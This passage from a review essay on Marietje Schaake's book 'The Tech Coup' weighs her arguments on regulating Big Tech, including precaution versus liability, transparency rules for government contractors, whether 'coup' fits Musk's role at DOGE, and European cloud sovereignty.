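Schaake did not directly answer Zingales about Europe's record. She did answer Lichfield, saying that Europe lacked anything like Silicon Valley long before it regulated technology. She blamed access to capital, differences between countries and the number of languages, which make it hard for a Swede to do business in Portugal.

This answers Atkinson's complaint about the GDPR better than it answers Zingales, because the precautionary principle has been in the EU treaties for most of the period Zingales was talking about. She could have pointed out instead that nobody has applied the principle to AI, so it can't be the reason Europe is behind in that field, though it may well be why Europe is behind in genetically modified crops.

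She also replied, more basically, that innovation isn't the highest goal. "If innovation suffers but democracy wins, is that so bad?" she asked. Zingales thought she was comparing imperfect technology with a perfect democracy. He said that elected Republican presidents had restricted stem-cell research in the United States, and he doubted that this had made society better off. He asked what guarantee there was that democratic intervention would improve things.

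Schaake said there was none. But people know how to reverse a rule made by an accountable public institution, and they have no such process for a big company's decision. His own example partly supports her. President Bush limited federal funding for stem-cell research in 2001, and President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. Voters got the policy changed, but the research lost more than seven years.

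The EU's postponement of its AI rules was a quicker and fairly open reversal. When the European Parliament voted on its position in March 2026, it accepted the delay but insisted on fixed dates and added a ban on "nudification" systems, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*. But companies can also lobby for reversals, and they can more easily weaken a rule that is easy to change.

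Schaake was blunter about the cost in a later interview, Farsight's *The Tech Coup*, from early 2025. When Farsight asked whether Europe's regulation comes with a major economic cost, she said, "It will. We will pay a price."

### A hypothetical facial-recognition product

Neither side worked through an example in the interview, so this one is invented. A company has developed glasses that use photographs scraped from the internet to show the wearer the name of any stranger in view.

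Under precaution, the company can't sell the glasses yet. The expert board decides that they need more research, and academics spend a year testing how often they name the wrong person and how easily a stalker could use them. The board might then approve them only for recognizing people who have agreed to it. Nobody gets stalked with them during that year, but blind people who want to know which friend has just walked in have to wait, and the company's lobbyists have a year to try to influence the board.

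Under a liability approach, the glasses go on sale immediately. A stalker uses them to find a woman's name and then her home, and she sues the company. She has to show what went wrong, that the company breached a duty, and that the breach caused her harm. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* explains that this is hard for people harmed by AI because the company holds the logs and documentation and can afford far more lawyers. Someone who stays away from a protest because the glasses might identify them probably has no case.

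Still, liability can prevent harm as well as pay for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that companies will test for risks before release if they expect to pay for the damage. Whether they do depends on how much they have to lose. If a large company faces a 10% chance of a $200 million judgment, a $5 million safety test that halves that chance cuts its expected loss from $20 million to $10 million, so the test is well worth buying. A start-up with $30 million can't lose more than that, so the same test cuts its expected loss only from $3 million to $1.5 million, which is less than the test costs.

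Liability would probably work better on Meta than on a small company like Clearview, and small companies are a large part of Schaake's argument. Precaution, by contrast, is harder on small companies, because a start-up may not survive a year's delay that a large company could.

Governments can combine liability with regulation. In the Financial Times' *How to close AI's accountability loophole*, a former director of the national AI office under President Biden points out that companies making cars, drugs and aircraft face both liability and special regulators. In Europe, a German court recently held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries (Willison, 2026). But the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability (Verfassungsblog, 2026), so Europeans harmed by AI won't have the common rules it would have brought.

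### What the hosts said after she left

After Schaake left, Zingales said that she had asked a really important question about managing innovation but that her answers "were not overwhelming to me". He accused her of waving the flag of democracy. He feared that in practice a few technocrats would decide what to hold back, and would do it badly and under enormous lobbying. He said that ancient China also managed innovation and didn't progress very fast.

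Zingales preferred the approach of Jonathan Haidt, an earlier guest on the show, which relies on parents keeping smartphones and social media away from their children. He said companies can easily capture an agency but not angry parents. He thought Schaake trusted experts and agencies more than ordinary people, and that in this respect she lacked a democratic spirit.

McLean was kinder. She liked the question of whom innovation serves but was unhappy with one answer. When she asked what to do about investors, who constantly press companies to make money, Schaake said the whole book was a critique of the fact that this is the bottom line. McLean wanted to know how anyone would change it. She also thought Schaake's message in the interview differed from the book's. Schaake
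 had wanted governments to step up in the book, but in the interview she talked about unexpected coalitions and national security officials who had begun to worry about depending on technology companies.

Schaake's other interviews partly support Zingales. She told Hendrix that laws should set out broad principles and leave more discretion to the bodies that enforce them, because detailed laws are out of date by the time they take effect. More discretion gives companies more decisions to lobby an agency about. As a safeguard, she suggested to Lichfield that each law include a requirement to review it, perhaps every four years. A parliament could then correct an agency that had grown too close to the industry, unless the parliament had also come under the industry's influence.

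Schaake told Stanford HAI that consumer choices aren't enough, because one person has so little power against a technology company, and that people should press their politicians instead, including at state level. This is a kind of bottom-up politics, but it still relies on governments to make the rules.

Zingales may well be right that parents will achieve more than an agency on children's phones, since a user, not a regulator, won the verdict against Meta. But McLean found the book most compelling on undersea cables and other infrastructure that private companies run with little oversight. Parents can't oversee that infrastructure, and Zingales didn't say who should if not a government agency.

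## Whether "coup" is the right word and who would carry out the remedies

Governments may be the only bodies able to oversee undersea cables, but they must also be willing to do so. Two mostly favourable reviews differ on how likely that is. Kolbe-Guyot calls Schaake's proposals realistic, and says that most excellent books on the subject either fizzle out when they get to solutions or suggest something far-fetched. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Great Outsourcing of Government* finds the ideas promising but says the book has little advice on how to muster the political will to pass them, particularly in a country where many people don't believe in competent government regulation.

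The two reviewers are partly answering different questions. Kolbe-Guyot asks whether a similar rule already exists somewhere, while the other reviewer asks whether American politicians would vote for it. The precautionary principle easily meets Kolbe-Guyot's test, but American politicians would probably reject it. Kolbe-Guyot also reports Schaake's view that change requires political will, but doesn't ask where that will would come from, so her praise doesn't answer the other reviewer's objection.

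The book helps explain why the political will is missing. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Schaake observes that 75 percent of the lobbyists newly hired by Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in 2019 came from Capitol Hill offices, other government jobs or political campaigns. A rule on how soon officials could become lobbyists would address this hiring directly, but Kolbe-Guyot's list of the final chapter's proposals doesn't include one.

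The same review complains that Schaake criticizes politicians but not the voters who keep electing them. This is a bit harsh, since by Schaake's account both American parties left the industry alone for about 30 years, so most voters never had a candidate who offered anything else. Bob on Books has a more useful version of the complaint, that Schaake doesn't discuss how to mobilize public advocacy, which the reviewer notes is already proving effective against data centres. But it is much harder to organize a neighbourhood against a cybersecurity contract than against a data centre, because people can see the data centre and its effect on their electricity bills.

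In an interview just before publication, Schaake told Hendrix that people outside the United States often underestimate what its courts, federal agencies and state legislatures can do while Congress is stuck. In a 2026 interview, she told Carducci that citizens should press politicians for a vision and use their power as consumers, "but politicians must lead." Her answer still relies on politicians, whose reluctance to act is the problem.

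### A request for records

According to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, the most promising proposal is the public accountability extension, which would hold contractors to the same transparency laws as the government.

A city pays a company to run the waiting list for public housing. The company's software scores every applicant, and one woman drops from 40th place to 900th without explanation. She asks the city for the records that show how this happened.

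Today, in many places, the city would send her the contract and say it doesn't have the rest. The company has the scoring rules, her data and any tests for errors, but freedom of information law doesn't cover it, so it can call the rules a trade secret or not reply. Under the extension, she could send her request to the company, which would have the same deadline and the same grounds for refusal as the city. She might discover that the software had confused her with a tenant who was evicted for not paying rent.

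Freedom of information laws usually exempt trade secrets. If the laws were extended to a city's contractors, those companies could use the exemption too, and would have far more reason to than the city does, so lawmakers would have to narrow it. The city would also have to require record-keeping in the contract, because a right to see records is useless if the company never kept any. A small contractor would need somebody to answer requests, and would presumably charge the city for it.

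Still, Florida's public records law already covers private companies that act on behalf of a public agency. That supports Kolbe-Guyot's view that the remedies are realistic. It also partly answers the other reviewer's objection, because a state can pass such a law without waiting for Congress.

### Zingales's alliance with India

On Capitalisn't, Zingales called Schaake "very honest" for saying in the book that she makes proposals without discussing whether they are feasible. He paraphrased her as saying that this discussion would jeopardize much of what she hopes for. Her choice is defensible, because very few proposals would remain if she included only those this year's Congress would accept. But it doesn't give readers any idea of what to try first. Kolbe-Guyot's inventory has 18 entries, grouped by theme rather than by urgency or difficulty.

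Zingales suggested an alliance between Europe and India. He said that together they have the largest population and GDP that neither American nor Chinese Big Tech has completely captured, so they could act as a "consumer union" and impose conditions on the companies that want to sell to them. But he wasn't sure how democratic India's government is, and he feared that the United States, financed by Big Tech, would win over two European countries and get them to stop any action.

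Schaake found the idea interesting but pointed out that it relies on market size, not democratic values. She said that people in both India and Europe have very different agendas. This is an especially serious problem for her because her book describes an Indian government that uses technology to suppress the opposition. A bloc of nearly two billion consumers could force a company to change its product, but the change might either protect people's privacy or give the police easier access to their messages.

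Schaake was more confident about Europe. She said vetoes cause trouble in foreign policy, but the EU is largely aligned on the single market and technology. Zingales's fear looks exaggerated here, because most EU market laws need only a qualified majority and it takes at least four countries to block one. Schaake added that one or two smaller countries could start and let others follow, which seems a more practical way to begin than a treaty with India.

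### Kolbe-Guyot's other criticisms

Kolbe-Guyot admires the remedies but not all of the book's reasoning. She says Schaake sometimes fails to distinguish technologies that are antidemocratic in themselves from companies that behave badly, and moves between the two within a single chapter. The distinction matters because a government should ban a product that is dangerous whoever runs it, but better oversight may be enough if the problem is the owner.

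Schaake's treatment of spyware shows the confusion. She wants to ban commercial spyware as an antidemocratic technology, but according to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, she also contends that Pegasus would be a valuable weapon against terrorists if an accountable agency such as the CIA had developed it. If so, she objects to the seller, not the technology. She was clearer when she told Zingales and McLean that Big Tech is dangerous because of its accumulated data, computing power, money and lobbyists, while the danger from small companies is sometimes the nature of the product. The book would be better organized if it had kept to that distinction.

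Kolbe-Guyot also finds it unclear at times how the solutions relate to the earlier chapters, and says that some issues are fully discussed only in the last one. She gives no examples, and several of the proposals do address problems from earlier chapters. Publishing the names of a project's investors would deal with the disguised bids for data centres, and an independent body to arbitrate cyber incidents would deal with companies and agencies blaming each other. The criticism applies better to the proposal to watermark AI-generated media, which has little to do with governments outsourcing their work.

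Kolbe-Guyot also objects more broadly to a sentence in which Schaake contrasts authoritarian states, which have gained from digital technology, with democracies that wrongly trust free markets to produce free societies. Kolbe-Guyot thinks this blames democracy for something that America's unfettered capitalism did, a point Schaake touches on only briefly. Schaake kept the sentence in the later edition, but she came close to agreeing in early 2025, when she told Farsight that the companies' conduct "just seems like naked capitalism." She also said that she is a liberal and thinks the market has overreached.

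Kolbe-Guyot is right about where the companies came from, but American capitalism can't explain everything. European governments had stricter rules and a different economic tradition, yet they signed the same contracts and became dependent on the same companies. Schaake explains this better by describing officials who outsourced a task until they could no longer judge how well it was done.

The last of these criticisms has held up best. Kolbe-Guyot says the book gives little attention to how Washington uses technology companies for control at home and influence abroad, which some scholars call "digital colonialism". She is therefore uneasy with the book's contrast between a China that directs its companies and a United States captured by its own. Schaake (2026) made much the same point a year later in *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, a January *Financial Times* column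 in which she described American technology companies as increasingly "instruments of American politics". She noted that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to essential digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. She was right to change her emphasis, but the change makes her book's title harder to defend, because a company that acts as Washington's instrument hasn't obviously taken power from Washington.

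### The word "coup"

A coup usually means that a small group seizes a government suddenly and illegally. The coup Schaake describes is slow, mostly legal and partly the government's own doing. When Radsch asked in October 2025 what made it a coup and not just a disruption, Schaake answered that technology executives had become "the governors of our time" without independent checks on them. That describes unaccountable power, but unaccountable power alone isn't a coup, since the only employer in a small town can have it too. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* took its headline from a different phrase in the book, "the great outsourcing of government", which fits most of Schaake's examples better.

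Kolbe-Guyot also doubted the word at first. When technology executives rushed to win the new Trump administration's favour, she saw "a strategic cozying up" and thought "coup" might be an overstatement. Within about a month, she decided that "corporate coup" was precisely the right description. By then Elon Musk, who was unelected, was cancelling government spending programs and pushing out civil servants through the so-called Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

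Lucid (2025), the newsletter of the historian Ruth Ben-Ghiat, also called Musk's actions "a new kind of coup" on 2 February, because he had taken over the government's payment systems and locked federal employees out of their computers. Schaake went further and told Rosen that events "may be going beyond a coup", because Musk was taking over state institutions and breaking down checks and balances.

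She then made a similar point in the later edition of the book. GCN Press' *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*, a favourable review, quotes new text from near the beginning. Schaake writes that the word "coup" "may not quite cover the full extent of the takeover" of the US government, and that a merger of politics with narrow business interests is sidestepping the rule of law. The paperback came out in September 2025, according to Ingram Academic. Musk had left the government more than three months earlier.

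Musk's role partly fits Schaake's definition of a coup, which includes power that governments hand over themselves, because President Trump handed Musk a great deal of it. But in her earlier examples, the government can't easily take the power back because it has lost the expertise or has no other supplier. Trump didn't need to replace Musk, so he could end the arrangement when he liked, and the presidency was no weaker after Musk left. The arrangement instead hurt Congress, which is supposed to control spending, and the civil servants who lost their jobs. That looks more like a president extending his own power with a businessman's help.

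A transparency law for contractors, one of Schaake's remedies, would not have stopped Musk, because he was working inside the government with the president's support. Congress and the courts could have stopped him, but the book's proposals do little to strengthen either against a president. Musk's actions were sudden and possibly illegal, as coups usually are, but they didn't depend on outsourcing, so the episode that persuaded people to accept the word "coup" is a rather poor example of what Schaake meant by it.

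Carducci asked Schaake in 2026 whether Musk's departure changed anything. She said that the problem was structural and had been urgent before Trump's re-election. Her answer defends the original argument well, since an army that depends on Starlink does so whatever job Musk holds. It is a weaker defence of the book's new text, which treats the merger of business and politics in Washington as the coup's next stage.

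The rest of her answer makes the word "coup" harder to defend. She said that Trump lets technology figures buy influence, and that companies think they will benefit more the more they please him. This closely resembles the cozying up that first made Kolbe-Guyot doubt the word. When Carducci asked who was using whom, Schaake said it was hard to see where the power really lay, and that it was very bad for democracy either way. She may well be right on both counts, but if she can't tell whether the companies or the president are in charge, she can't be sure that the companies have carried out a coup.

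### From American partners to European contracts

Events in Washington had a clearer effect on Schaake's remedies. She told Radsch that she had still hoped for "forces in the US that we could count on" when she wrote the book. By October 2025 she thought the United States had stopped taking part in efforts to govern AI, and that the transatlantic relationship as Europeans had known it was over. This left one proposal in her final chapter, that democracies cooperate on digital rules, without its largest partner.

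Schaake now stressed procurement, and wanted criteria for cancelling existing contracts and new criteria for signing others. She said European taxpayers were "feeding the monster that's attacking them". The book already included procurement and a public stack, so the main change is in who would do the work. This change is sensible because governments are among the technology companies' biggest customers, and a minister can refuse to renew a contract without first persuading a parliament to pass a law. For Europe, at least, that partly answers the objection about political will.

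Schaake's reply to people who think Europe can't replace American technology is that it hasn't tried. She told Radsch that Ukraine had become a leading producer of drones because it had to, and that the EU is much richer. The comparison is encouraging but a little too simple, because a drone is a far smaller product than a cloud service that runs a country's tax system. She doesn't expect civil servants to write all the software. When Farsight asked whether private companies were better equipped to build and maintain digital systems, she said "Definitely", provided the state sets rules for them. She also wants a European capital union, so that start-ups can find money without moving to the United States, though she admitted the EU has been talking about one for 20 years.

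In a January 2026 column, Schaake explains what the contracts should prevent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell Europeans "sovereign" cloud services that keep data inside Europe. Schaake objects that an American law, the Cloud Act, lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. She quotes a cybersecurity expert who compares these services to vegan chicken breast, arguing that technology is either sovereign or foreign. A European supplier isn't always safe either. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud firm that hosts the identity system people use for taxes and benefits.

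Schaake concludes that governments must write sovereignty into their contracts, but she doesn't say what the clauses should contain. In a case like Solvinity's, an obvious clause would let the government end the contract without penalty if a foreign company bought the supplier. It would be easy to write, but useful only if the government had another supplier ready.

The column gives no costs or timetable. Encompass' *Building Europe's technical sovereignty* estimates that a European digital infrastructure, or "EuroStack", would cost around €300 billion over a decade, and warns that this may be too low. That is about €65 a year for every person in the EU, which is affordable if the alternative is as dangerous as Schaake believes, but it is a lot to ask for without saying who would pay or what to build first.

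On responsibility, she points to the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which was still being prepared when she wrote and which the Commission proposed in June. Lawfare explains that it would set four levels of sovereignty for public cloud contracts, mainly in areas such as defence, policing and justice, and usually let member states decide which level each contract needs. According to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, the third level excludes foreign control and the fourth requires full European development and control. But the Commission could approve non-EU countries whose companies would be eligible up to level three. The proposal is therefore more flexible than Schaake's choice between sovereign and foreign. That is probably wise, since a town's library catalogue doesn't need the same protection as its police records.

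National governments would carry out most of the remedies. They would decide how sensitive their data is, check suppliers, enforce the terms, and have to change suppliers if one broke the rules. RUSI says many governments would first have to develop the ability to audit cloud companies. On Schaake's account, governments lost this expertise by outsourcing, so they would need to hire auditors before they could safely rewrite the contracts.
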